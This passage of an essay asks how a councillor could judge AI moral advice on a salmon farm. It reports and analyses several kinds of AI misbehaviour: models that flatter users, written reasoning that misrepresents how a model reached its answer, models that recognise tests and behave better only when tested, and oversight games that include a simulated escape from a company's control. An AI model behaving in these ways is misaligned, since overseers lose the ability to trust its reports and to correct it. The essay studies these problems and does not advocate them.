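Another explanation, which Bentham's Bulldog also considers, is that reasoning only makes a system's views more coherent. A consistent Kantian and a consistent utilitarian can disagree indefinitely, but coherence could lead systems to agree if they had similar starting points. Suppose all the systems learned from people that suffering is bad, and then removed the exception that people make for fish. They would agree about the farm. Their agreement would fit both a realist's view that they had discovered something about fish and a sceptic's view that they had made a human attitude more consistent.

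Developers could test the sceptic's explanation by having some systems begin by caring mostly about suffering, and others about loyalty or fairness. If they all moved towards the same view as they reasoned, shared starting values could not explain it. Some convergence might still have a practical explanation, since any agents that need to cooperate would probably come to value keeping promises, whether or not breaking them is wrong independently of anyone's attitudes.

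### Persistent disagreement

Suppose instead that the five systems keep disagreeing after they have seen the same facts and answered one another's arguments. If there is a correct answer about the farm, at least one system is wrong. Disagreement also limits how accurate the systems can be, just as reversals on reworded questions do for a single system. If two systems disagree on 40 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions, at most one can be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

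The pattern of disagreement among AI systems could suggest its cause. If systems from the same company agreed with each other but not with other companies' systems, the likely explanation would be how their developers tuned them. If copies of one system gave different answers to the same question, its training had probably not given it a settled answer.

There could be moral truth even if AI systems persistently disagreed about it. Historians still disagree about whether Richard III had his nephews killed, although there is a fact about whether he did. Disagreement would be more troubling if AI systems came to agree about mathematics, physics and forecasts but kept disagreeing about ethics, however capable they became. That would suggest that good reasoning settles moral questions only for systems with the right starting points.

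## Evidence from training, incentives and internal workings

If the five systems disagree about the salmon farm, the councillor might ask how each came to its view. Goldman compares a novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and how good his eyesight is. The councillor can similarly look at how each system's developers trained it and what they stood to gain.

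Goldman's fourth source of evidence is an expert's interests and biases. Developers repeatedly adjust an AI system to give answers that score well, so its biases depend partly on what the scoring rewarded.

### How approval can produce flattery

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong:

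1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, without letting it move too far from its original behaviour.
4. If the raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, such answers score higher, so the third step makes them more common.

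In the standard version, the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are e^d, where d is the difference between their scores. Tuning multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is how strongly the developers choose to favour high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so each unit of β multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that originally agreed with users half the time would agree 60 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 5, so the raters' slight preference would become a strong bias in the model.

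The effect is smaller if the model already gives nearly the same answer whatever the user thinks. A model that originally agreed with the user 1 per cent of the time would agree about 7 per cent of the time at β = 5. Flattery is therefore less likely to change a system's verdict on torturing fish for fun than on the farm, where its original answers probably varied.

Raters seem to prefer answers that agree with or validate the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed Anthropic's training data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined three other collections of human and automated preferences. Among answers to requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred ones offered emotional validation, compared with 33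 per cent of the rejected ones. This difference is small, but tuning can enlarge it.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty for agreement that would stop tuning from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty would correct only that bias, so if the raters also gave too little weight to fish welfare, the system could still learn that mistake from them.

### Siding with whoever asks

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of posts from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The readers may have misjudged some of these cases, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily flattering the writer.

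*ELEPHANT* reduced this problem by asking about each quarrel twice, once from each side. It took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged blameless and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then judged whether each narrator was at fault. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of the quarrels. The figure was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68 per cent for the smallest Llama model.

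In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test with newer models on 1,000 of these quarrels. They tested each model in its consumer app and through its API, the connection programmers use. The table shows the share of quarrels in which each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
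| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

These figures probably overstate the flattery. The models could only answer that the narrator was or was not at fault, and in some quarrels neither person is. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and a sensible person might excuse both of them. The retold stories may also leave out damaging details. But a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score.

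None of this explains why three of the models cleared both narrators so much more often in the app than through the API, since the quarrels were the same. If the app runs the same underlying model, that model could tell the two sides apart more often than its answers in the app suggest. A system that can judge well may therefore not report its best judgment. Klem and Peters could not determine what caused the difference, though they note that companies often give their apps extra instructions meant to make them warm and supportive. Researchers mostly test models through APIs, so the councillor cannot assume that published results apply to the app on her phone.

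An AI system that flatters its users can also pass a test of consistency. When Klem and Peters gave the apps each pair of stories three times, the result was the same every time in 91 per cent of cases.

The councillor could run her own version of the test, asking about the farm once as the daughter of one of its workers and once as an animal-welfare campaigner. If the advice favoured whichever side she claimed to be on, she should give it little weight. Hiding her identity may not be enough to prevent this. *ELEPHANT* reports that GPT-4o cleared both sides in 40 per cent of the quarrels, and still did so in 35 per cent after the stories were rewritten in the third person.

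A sycophantic system can still provide useful evidence when it disagrees with the councillor. Suppose it repeats her view on half of all questions and judges the rest for itself, with 90 per cent accuracy. It would agree with her 95 per cent of the time when she was right and 55 per cent when she was wrong, so its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. It would disagree with her 45 per cent of the time when she was wrong and 5 per cent when she was right, a ratio of 9 in favour of her being wrong. That ratio is the same as if the system always judged for itself. The advice to close the farm surprised the councillor, which makes flattery a less likely explanation. But if her question had dwelt on crowding and parasites, the system might have been agreeing with a view she only seemed to hold.

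### What developers stand to gain

Companies have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, flattery was no less effective when the model used a neutral, machine-like tone, so the councillor can't protect herself by choosing a system that sounds impersonal.

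Too much flattery can also be bad for business. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Commercial pressure may therefore favour flattery that users do not notice.

A company that worries about lawsuits or bad publicity might also prefer vague answers. *ELEPHANT* found that models avoided giving direct guidance in 84 per cent of their replies to requests for advice, compared with 21 per cent for people. Legal caution is one possible reason, but the models may also have learned from raters that vague answers seem polite. A system's advice on how strictly governments should regulate AI, or how far people should rely on it, deserves more suspicion than its advice on a salmon farm, because every AI company has a stake in those questions.

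Developers publish statements of the values they intend their models to have, and outsiders can compare these with how the models behave. For example, OpenAI claimed when it released GPT-5 that it had worked to minimise sycophancy. In the *ELEPHANT* tests, GPT-5 told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault 22 per cent of the time, an improvement on GPT-4o's 40 per cent. But it accepted users' unsupported assumptions more often than any of the other ten models.

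A published statement does not show which answers the raters rewarded, and a developer who wants an honest system may still train a flattering one by accident. Outsiders can look for some biases without access to the training. They could ask the system to judge the same questionable conduct twice, naming its developer in one version and a rival company in the other. If the system was consistently more lenient towards its developer, they would have found a bias without deciding how bad the conduct was.

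### The argument from origins

Suppose a developer removed every trace of flattery and self-interest. Someone could still object that the system's moral views have the wrong kind of origin:

1. The system has its moral views because raters approved of them.
2. The raters would have approved of the same views whatever the moral truth was.
3. Therefore, if the system's views match the moral truth, this is a coincidence.
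4. Therefore, nobody should trust those views without independent evidence that they are correct.

The philosopher Sharon Street made a similar argument about people in 2006. As *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) explains it, human moral feelings evolved mainly because they helped small groups of hunter-gatherers cooperate. If moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, feelings that evolved for this purpose would be accurate only by an extraordinary coincidence. Eyesight is different, because an animal that sees predators where they are is more likely to survive.

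Koon imagines aliens who feel morally forbidden to enter certain regions of their planet. Visiting scientists discover that these regions were probably once radioactive. The radiation damaged the aliens' eggs and sperm, so evolution favoured those who felt they had to stay away. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they are no longer justified in believing that entering the regions is wrong, unless they have support for the belief from another source that is not open to the same doubt.

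When a model is trained on mathematics, a program can check its answers and reward only the correct ones, so the training is more like the evolution of eyesight, which favoured accuracy. Training on human approval of moral answers rewards whatever the raters approve of, so it is more like the evolution of moral feelings unless their approval depends on what is actually right.

The second step of the argument is therefore the one to question. Raters approve of some answers because they think the answers are right, so if they judge moral questions better than chance, their approval is some evidence of what is true. In that case, the system's correct views would not be a coincidence. But approval alone would give us no reason to expect the system to be right where its raters were wrong, as a moral expert must sometimes be. Evidence that it could do this would have to come from elsewhere, such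 as its ability to reason.

Someone could defend the second step by arguing, as Street does, that if moral realism is true, human moral judgments have no reliable connection to the truth. But the same doubt would then apply to the councillor and anyone else who checked the system's answers, so they could not consistently use this argument to dismiss the system's moral views while trusting their own. Koon hopes that people who accept the argument about evolution will give up moral realism rather than the claim to know anything about morality.

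The possibility that people are also unreliable does not make the system any more trustworthy. Because it learned from human writing and human ratings, it may have inherited people's moral errors and also acquired faults of its own, such as a habit of flattery. The councillor can reasonably trust ordinary moral judgment in general and still distrust a system that changes its verdict to suit the user.

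### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

Suppose the system recommends closing the fish farm and explains that the fish suffer terribly. Its recommendation might depend on their suffering, or on a sign that the councillor favours closure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if this were an accurate record of how they reached the answer, she could read it to find out which.

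A model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can systematically misrepresent what determined its answer, and Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely produced such unfaithful reasoning. These models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

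A system's written reasoning can still reveal that its advice is unreliable. If the system wrote that it should agree with the councillor because she seemed to want the farm closed, she would have a strong reason to discount its advice. She would learn much less from reasoning that mentioned only fish and jobs, because it might omit the real basis for the verdict.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could provide a more direct test. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Schacht and Lanquillon disabled parts of a model, observed what changed, and identified groups of artificial neurons specialised for different kinds of moral concern. In the farm case, researchers could look for internal activity linked to animal suffering and activity linked to the user's opinion. They could suppress each in turn and ask the question again. If the verdict changed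 only when they suppressed the activity linked to the user's opinion, the system's explanation about the fish would be misleading.

If the verdict instead depended on the activity linked to suffering, that would be evidence of moral competence. It would also help with the facsimile problem, which reading the system's answers cannot do. But one group of neurons may do several jobs, so suppressing it could change the verdict for an unrelated reason. Even if that were ruled out, the test would show only that the fish's suffering affected the verdict. The councillor also needs to know whether the system gave that suffering the right weight.

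Internal changes that improve one kind of honesty may do little for another. *ELEPHANT* tested a large Llama model with an internal adjustment meant to make it more truthful. The adjusted model offered much less emotional validation than the ordinary one to people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. But it still told both sides they were not in the wrong in 62 per cent of quarrels, compared with 67 per cent for the ordinary model.

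Looking inside a system would be especially useful if the system could recognise when someone was testing it. A system that recognised every test could flatter users only in ordinary conversations. It would then be as likely to pass as an honest system, however long the test was, so passing would not help testers tell the two apart. If the system missed some test questions, a longer test would be more likely to catch it. For example, a system that recognised 80 per cent of test questions and gave a flattering answer to half of the others would have about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten questions undetected, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through fifty. Testers who could not make their questions look like ordinary requests could instead search for internal activity that appeared mainly during tests. If suppressing that activity made the system side with users more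 often, its good test results would be poor evidence of how it would advise the councillor.

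## Whether a less competent judge can certify a more competent one

The councillor could leave the testing to people who know more about ethics than she does, such as a panel of moral philosophers. They would probably catch mistakes that she would miss. But if the system reasons about morality better than any human does, the philosophers would also be judging something more competent than themselves. A sceptic could then extend Cholbi's doubt about novices to everyone:

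1. To certify that a system answers moral questions correctly, a judge must be able to tell that its answers are correct.
2. Anyone who can tell that an answer is correct could have reached it herself.
3. Anyone who could have reached all the system's answers is at least as competent as the system.
4. Therefore, no judge less competent than the system can certify that it answers moral questions correctly.

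The second premise is the easiest to attack, because in many fields people recognise good work that they could not have produced.

### Recognising good work

Students can often check, line by line, a proof they could never have found. An average chess player would not have thought of a grandmaster's winning sacrifice, but she can follow the moves to checkmate once someone shows her. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophy is similar, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

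A student can use rules to check whether each line of a proof follows, and a chess player can see who wins. Derek Parfit's readers have no such check on his moral conclusions. They can recognise his skill because he draws distinctions other people missed and anticipates objections, but they can't tell from this whether he is right, and many who admire his arguments reject his conclusions.

People sometimes recognise a moral point they would not have thought of. Suppose the system reminds the councillor that the council refused a licence to a mink farm last year because the cages were too crowded. She had not made the connection, but she sees at once that she must either treat the salmon the same way or explain the difference. She finds it much harder to judge whether ninety jobs are enough of a difference. People may therefore find it much easier to recognise inconsistencies and relevant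 facts than to come up with them, but only slightly easier to recognise the right way to weigh them than to work it out themselves.

There is little direct evidence about this, and Kilov and colleagues' comparison of philosophers' answers with the public's leaves the question open.

A judge can also make up for lower ability by taking longer. If the panel spent a year studying the salmon farm case, it might reach the verdict that the system gave in seconds, and could then certify it. This works only for questions that people can settle with enough time, but a system that reasons better than any human would be most useful on questions that people can't settle.

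### How good the first judges are

Many philosophers hold that their training makes their moral intuitions more reliable than other people's. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes Jesper Ryberg's objection that practice produces expertise only if there is some independent way to tell good judgments from bad ones. A mathematician can find out that a proof fails, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because it conflicts with her intuition about a case does not usually discover later that she was right. Rini replies that Ryberg's requirements are too strict, since they would also rule out expertise in physics, medicine and law. Law is the closest of these to ethics, because often the only check on one judge's ruling is the opinion of other judges. Doctors and physicists can more often check their judgments against results, such as whether a patient recovers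 or an experiment succeeds.

Experiments give some reason to doubt philosophers' intuitions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which moral philosophers read well-known cases, such as versions of the trolley problem, influenced their judgments as much as it influenced other people's. This remained true when the researchers accounted for how much the philosophers had reflected and how familiar they were with the cases.

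In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five other effects. In one case, Carl can make a loud noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. Across all five cases, wording of this kind significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

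Only laypeople showed a significant effect in the shark case, so the philosophers may have done better there, but Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. The largest effect came from a case that described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. Philosophers were clearly susceptible to it, although it was the best-known case in the study.

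Philosophers disagree about what their training gives them. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed 4,087 philosophers for *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* (2022), which Bina and colleagues cite. Respondents widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but were divided over whether they are also better at judging them. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that people who are better at analysing a problem will also judge it better, all else being equal, because they understand it better. But all else may not be equal if a philosopher has spent her career defending a theory that gives the wrong answer. Some philosophers are also more modest about their own expertise than about their profession's. Those interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not consider themselves ethics experts, although the committees had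 recruited them for their knowledge of ethics.

None of this rules out philosophers as judges of AI systems. Quick verdicts on scenarios about sharks and trolleys are a poor guide to how well someone can assess a long argument. Once researchers know about an order effect, they can remove most of it by showing the answers to different graders in different orders. They can't correct for a bias that nobody has noticed, as could happen if the whole profession undervalued fish.

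### A ladder of evaluators

In the July 2026 essay that describes Shulman's plan, Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder" that would start with human philosophers:

1. Philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the systems, until they do philosophy somewhat better than most of the philosophers.
3. The improved systems grade the next generation, which grades the generation after it, and so on.

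The graders would mark the system's skill rather than its agreement with them. A philosopher who wants the farm closed should give high marks to an excellent argument for keeping it open. If she rewarded agreement, she would train the system to mimic her opinions. A conclusion that is wrong enough can still count against a system, because a system that decides the Earth is flat must have made a serious mistake somewhere.

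The drawback of this rule is that a brilliant argument for a false conclusion also scores highly. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that systems might keep gaining skill without converging on the truth, but thinks that enough skill will probably reveal which moral theories are true, just as enough competence in biology reveals that evolution happened. Biologists could check their theory against fossils and living species, so the comparison holds only if moral philosophers have something similar to check theirs against.

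The plan also requires every generation to recognise reasoning better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this ability might fail at some level, but would find it surprising if it failed abruptly. However, it could also fade gradually, with each generation of graders recognising good work slightly less well than the one before and still giving its marks with complete confidence.

Even the second rung could be a problem, because AI graders do not automatically share experts' standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a leading model agreed much less with expert consensus without calibration to the experts' judgments, and that rewriting its instructions did not close the gap. Developers could calibrate the first AI graders to the philosophers' marks, but the graders would also pick up the philosophers' mistakes, and the higher rungs would have no expert marks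 to use.

### How errors build up

If each generation of graders has a 95 per cent chance of passing correct standards to the next, and lost standards are never recovered, the standards have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten steps and about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving twenty steps, each step would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

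This may be too pessimistic, because a more capable generation might notice its predecessors' mistake. If each generation that inherited bad standards had a 20 per cent chance of correcting them, the chance of having correct standards would never fall below 80 per cent, however many generations there were. A proof-checking program that stays the same throughout could provide the correction in mathematics, but in ethics it would have to come from graders whose teachers had the wrong standards.

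A small bias that always points in the same direction does more damage than random errors of the same size. For example, a system might write 1,000 answers that vary in quality and, independently, in how much they play down animal suffering. The grader gives 1 point for each standard deviation of quality (a standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary). Without realising it, she also gives 0.2 points for each standard deviation of playing down suffering. Developers then train the next system to write like the 100 highest-scoring answers.

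The first round improves quality by about 1.7 standard deviations and makes the answers play down animal suffering more, by about 0.34 standard deviations. If the answers keep varying as much as before and later graders share the bias, the increase after ten rounds is about 3.4 standard deviations. The average answer would then play down animal suffering more than all but about one in 3,000 of the original answers did. If the grader's errors had instead been random but similar in size, quality would have risen just as fast, but the treatment of animals would typically have drifted by only about 0.3 standard deviations, in either direction.

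Running several ladders and comparing their results would help expose random errors, but not this bias if all the ladders started with the same philosophers.

### Weak teachers and strong students

AI researchers have tested whether a strong model can outperform a weaker one that trains it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family:

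1. They trained a small model on correct answers, so that it became a moderately good supervisor.
2. They had the supervisor answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on its answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the copy trained on correct answers the student had closed. For example, if the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the copy 80, the student has closed half the gap.

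On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded it for favouring its own confident predictions over the supervisor's answers. Those answers apparently showed GPT-4 what the task was, and GPT-4 used what it already knew to do the task better. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proved that this can happen in a simple mathematical model, where a student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and gets the harder ones from its earlier training.

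The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like grading advice. The students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. The researchers also tried a short chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This helped considerably with chess puzzles, but only a little with the language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences. Four of the 22 language tasks came from the ETHICS dataset, but the published graphs omit the tasks' names, so readers can't tell how well the method worked on moral questions.

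The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors random, the students learned to ignore them and did far better than the supervisor. In another experiment, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, which made its errors very easy to copy. The students then recovered almost none of the gap, and only about 5 per cent of it even with the reward for trusting their own answers.

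This is discouraging for ethics, because a model trained on human writing can predict human moral opinions well, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems may imitate people more easily than their students imitated small models. Later studies found other limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image-recognition benchmark, students recovered a smaller share of the gap when the supervisor was further behind. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a student needs a fairly good supervisor and should not train on its answers for too long, or it will also learn the supervisor's errors.

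*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an encouraging result. A strong model that learned from several weak supervisors at once usually came to rely most on the best of them, although nobody had told it which one that was. A system that learned from many people's moral judgments might likewise learn whose judgments to rely on.

All these researchers had an answer key, so they could tell when a student had surpassed its teacher. Disputed moral questions have no such key, so nobody can train the third model or measure the gap. Rewarding a student for trusting its own answers is also risky without a key. It helped on the language tasks because the student was usually right when it confidently disagreed with its teacher. If a system confidently told the philosophers that they were wrong about fish, the same reward would make it more confident whether or not it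 was right.

### Oversight as the gap grows

A system might also try to mislead its judges. "Scalable oversight" methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often such supervision succeeds in four games where one model tries to defeat another's oversight. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind her opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time.

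"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often an overseer succeeds when it is 400 Elo points behind the system it oversees in general ability. The rate was 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from a company's control, 10.0 per cent in finding hidden flaws in code, and 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, where players try to identify a secret killer. It was 51.7 per cent in debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four rates fell further against stronger systems.

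These estimates already allow for a ladder, in which each system helps to oversee a slightly stronger one. The underlying formula shows when a ladder is useful. If an overseer would win half the time against an equally capable opponent, it would win 9 per cent of the time against one 400 points stronger. With two steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 24 per cent of the time, but both must succeed, so the ladder would work only 6 per cent of the time.

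Now suppose that catching a deception is easier than carrying one out, by the equivalent of 400 points. A single step would succeed 50 per cent of the time, two steps 58 per cent, and four steps 52 per cent. In this example, the ladder helps only because the judge's task is much easier than the opponent's. Nobody knows whether judges have a comparable advantage in ethics.

The models in these experiments are now old, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues also told their models to deceive, so the figures provide little evidence about a sincere adviser. But the games were easier to study than moral advice because someone could determine who had won.

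### Whether philosophy is too hard

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and that every way of getting AI systems to do this looks likely to go wrong. People could solve the problems first, but they have not managed to so far. They could have AI systems learn philosophy from humans. Or they could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning and build that understanding into the systems, which Dai calls solving metaphilosophy.

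The ladder lacks an account of what makes a moral argument good that is as exact as mathematicians' account of a valid proof. Solving metaphilosophy would provide one, and Dai suggests that an AI system might then be able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

One commenter replies that listing a few difficult routes may only show a lack of imagination. Dai answers that if people keep looking for plausible approaches and all of them seem hard, that is still evidence of difficulty. Another commenter asks how much philosophy a fairly good future requires, as opposed to the best possible one. The question matters to the councillor too, because she does not need a complete moral theory to vote well on one farm. Dai accepts that people might get lucky, but doesn't think they should rely on it.

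The main disagreement is about whether AI systems can help. Dai points out that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so systems that are bad at philosophy will not be much use in solving it. He also expects companies to invest more in technical ability, because customers will pay for it. A commenter replies that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI systems may have more room to surpass them in philosophy than in technology. This is possible, but even if the systems improved a great deal, someone would still have to confirm the improvement.

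### What a weaker judge can certify

The sceptical argument assumes that a judge must certify the system's answers as correct. She could certify something less.

A less competent judge could certify that a system avoids certain errors. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that experts who cannot find the right answer can often identify a wrong one. A fish vet may not know what a council should do about a salmon farm, but she can rule out leaving the fish unfed in their pens after the farm closes. Suppose each question has four options, one of them right, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if it picks ruled-out options on 10 per cent of all questions, it is wrong on about 30 per cent of them. Nobody needs to know the right answers to make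 this estimate. In ethics, though, experts would mostly rule out the obviously bad options, which a capable system would avoid anyway, so this method would underestimate the system's error rate.

A weaker judge can also certify that one system is better than another. Suppose the panel prefers the better system's answer only 60 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will still prefer that system overall about 98 per cent of the time after comparing the two on 101 questions. A consistent preference for long answers or familiar conclusions would not average out. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests a comparison of this kind, a survey asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Even if the philosophers were right to answer yes, the systems might be wrong about most of the hardest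 questions.

Finally, a judge can certify that a system is reliable on a particular range of questions. If the system correctly answers 300 questions chosen at random from that range, its error rate across the range is probably below 1 per cent, since a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. But the result may not extend to harder questions. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on chess puzzles in general, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

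The philosophers could also test the system on harder questions, ones they had settled only after months of work, just as the councillor could use verdicts she reached after a week's thought. If some of those questions required weighing animals' suffering against people's livelihoods, the councillor would learn more about how well the system judges the farm case than she would from 300 correct answers about lying and theft. She would still be relying on the philosophers to have settled those questions correctly.

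## What the tests would show if moral truth depends on attitudes or does not exist

The philosophers can settle a question correctly only if it has a correct answer. Anti-realists deny that moral questions have answers that are correct regardless of anyone's attitudes, but they disagree about what makes a moral answer correct, or whether anything does. A test that works if one of their views is true may measure nothing if another is, because the views differ on what a moral expert would be an expert in.

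### What an expert would know

Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to someone's standards. In her interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath distinguishes individual relativists, who look to the speaker's own values, from cultural relativists, who look to the moral code of the speaker's culture. For cultural relativists, a moral expert knows a group's standards and what they imply, much as an etiquette expert knows that a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person. Michael Smith uses this rule, Philippa Foot's example, in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) to distinguish recognising a norm from embracing it. A moral expert of this kind could likewise recognise all of the group's standards without embracing any of them.

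On Sharon Street's constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Suppose the councillor thinks that crowded cages were a reason to refuse the mink farm its licence, and can find no relevant difference between mink and salmon. Crowding is then a reason for her to vote against the salmon farm, even if she has not noticed. She can be wrong about what her values imply, but nothing outside them could show that they were all mistaken. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture people. On this view, an expert knows what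 follows from a person's own values.

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them vividly. Kawall stresses that the observer's approval makes the act right, rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. Everyone's moral claims concern the same observer, so people who disagree about the farm really do disagree, as *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) points out. On this view, a moral expert would know what the observer approves of.

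In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) replaces the observer with us. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. On this view, facts about value are facts about human psychology, though people can still be wrong about them. An expert would know what we would value under those conditions, which requires an answer to Lewis's question "Who are 'we'?"

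Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude rather than a belief. Early emotivists such as A. J. Ayer thought that condemning fish farms was roughly like booing them. Later expressivists such as Allan Gibbard compare a moral judgment to a plan or to accepting a norm. Simon Blackburn, in his "quasi-realism", tries to explain how people can still treat such judgments like beliefs, arguing about them and calling some mistaken. For expressivists, a moral expert would be good at reaching attitudes that other people can come to share. Calling her an expert would partly express a willingness to be guided by her.

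Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie, agree with realists that moral judgments express beliefs, but think that nothing makes those beliefs true. They would deny both that the council ought to close the farm and that it ought to renew the licence. If they are right, an expert could know only the facts and the logic. The expert might still be useful to the councillor, who wants to know which vote would serve her own aims.

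### How far this matters to deference

McGrath thinks that deferring to a moral expert can make sense for non-realists as well as realists. She thinks metaethics, the study of what morality is, matters much less here than one might expect, because any view on which people can get moral questions wrong leaves room for experts. Kantian constructivists, for example, ask whether someone could will that everybody act on her principle. A principle of breaking promises whenever it is convenient fails, because if everybody acted on it, nobody would trust promises and so nobody could make one. Some people will be better than others at working out which principles pass, just as some are better at mathematics.

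Expressivists have a harder time explaining how deference works. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that nobody can forget the difference between right and wrong, because knowing it involves caring, and ceasing to care is not forgetting. The councillor could learn where the stadium is by being told, but it is less clear that being told could make her care about fish. McGrath replies that people acquire the moral belief first and the caring follows. Expressivists cannot say quite this, since they think the attitude comes without a prior belief. But Gibbard allows that one person's finding a norm credible can give another a reason to accept it.

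In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira add that some moral questions have the same answer for everyone under David Velleman's constructivism. Velleman thinks every agent aims at self-understanding, and that this aim gives people with different values a shared core of moral themes. An expert on these shared themes could advise anyone, but advice on anything else would have to suit the person receiving it.

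Davia and Palmira think that if the answer does depend on who is asking, it is easy to explain why deference seems wrong, because there is no objective fact to defer about. This gives John a good reason not to copy Stephanie's opinion about meat, since her values may differ from his. But on Street's view, he could still sensibly defer to her about what he has reason to do if she knew his values and could work out their implications better than he could. An AI system could likewise advise the councillor based on the councillor's own values, as an accountant advises a client based on the client's own figures.

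### What each test would measure

| View | Past verdicts | Checkable questions | Arguments | Agreement among systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
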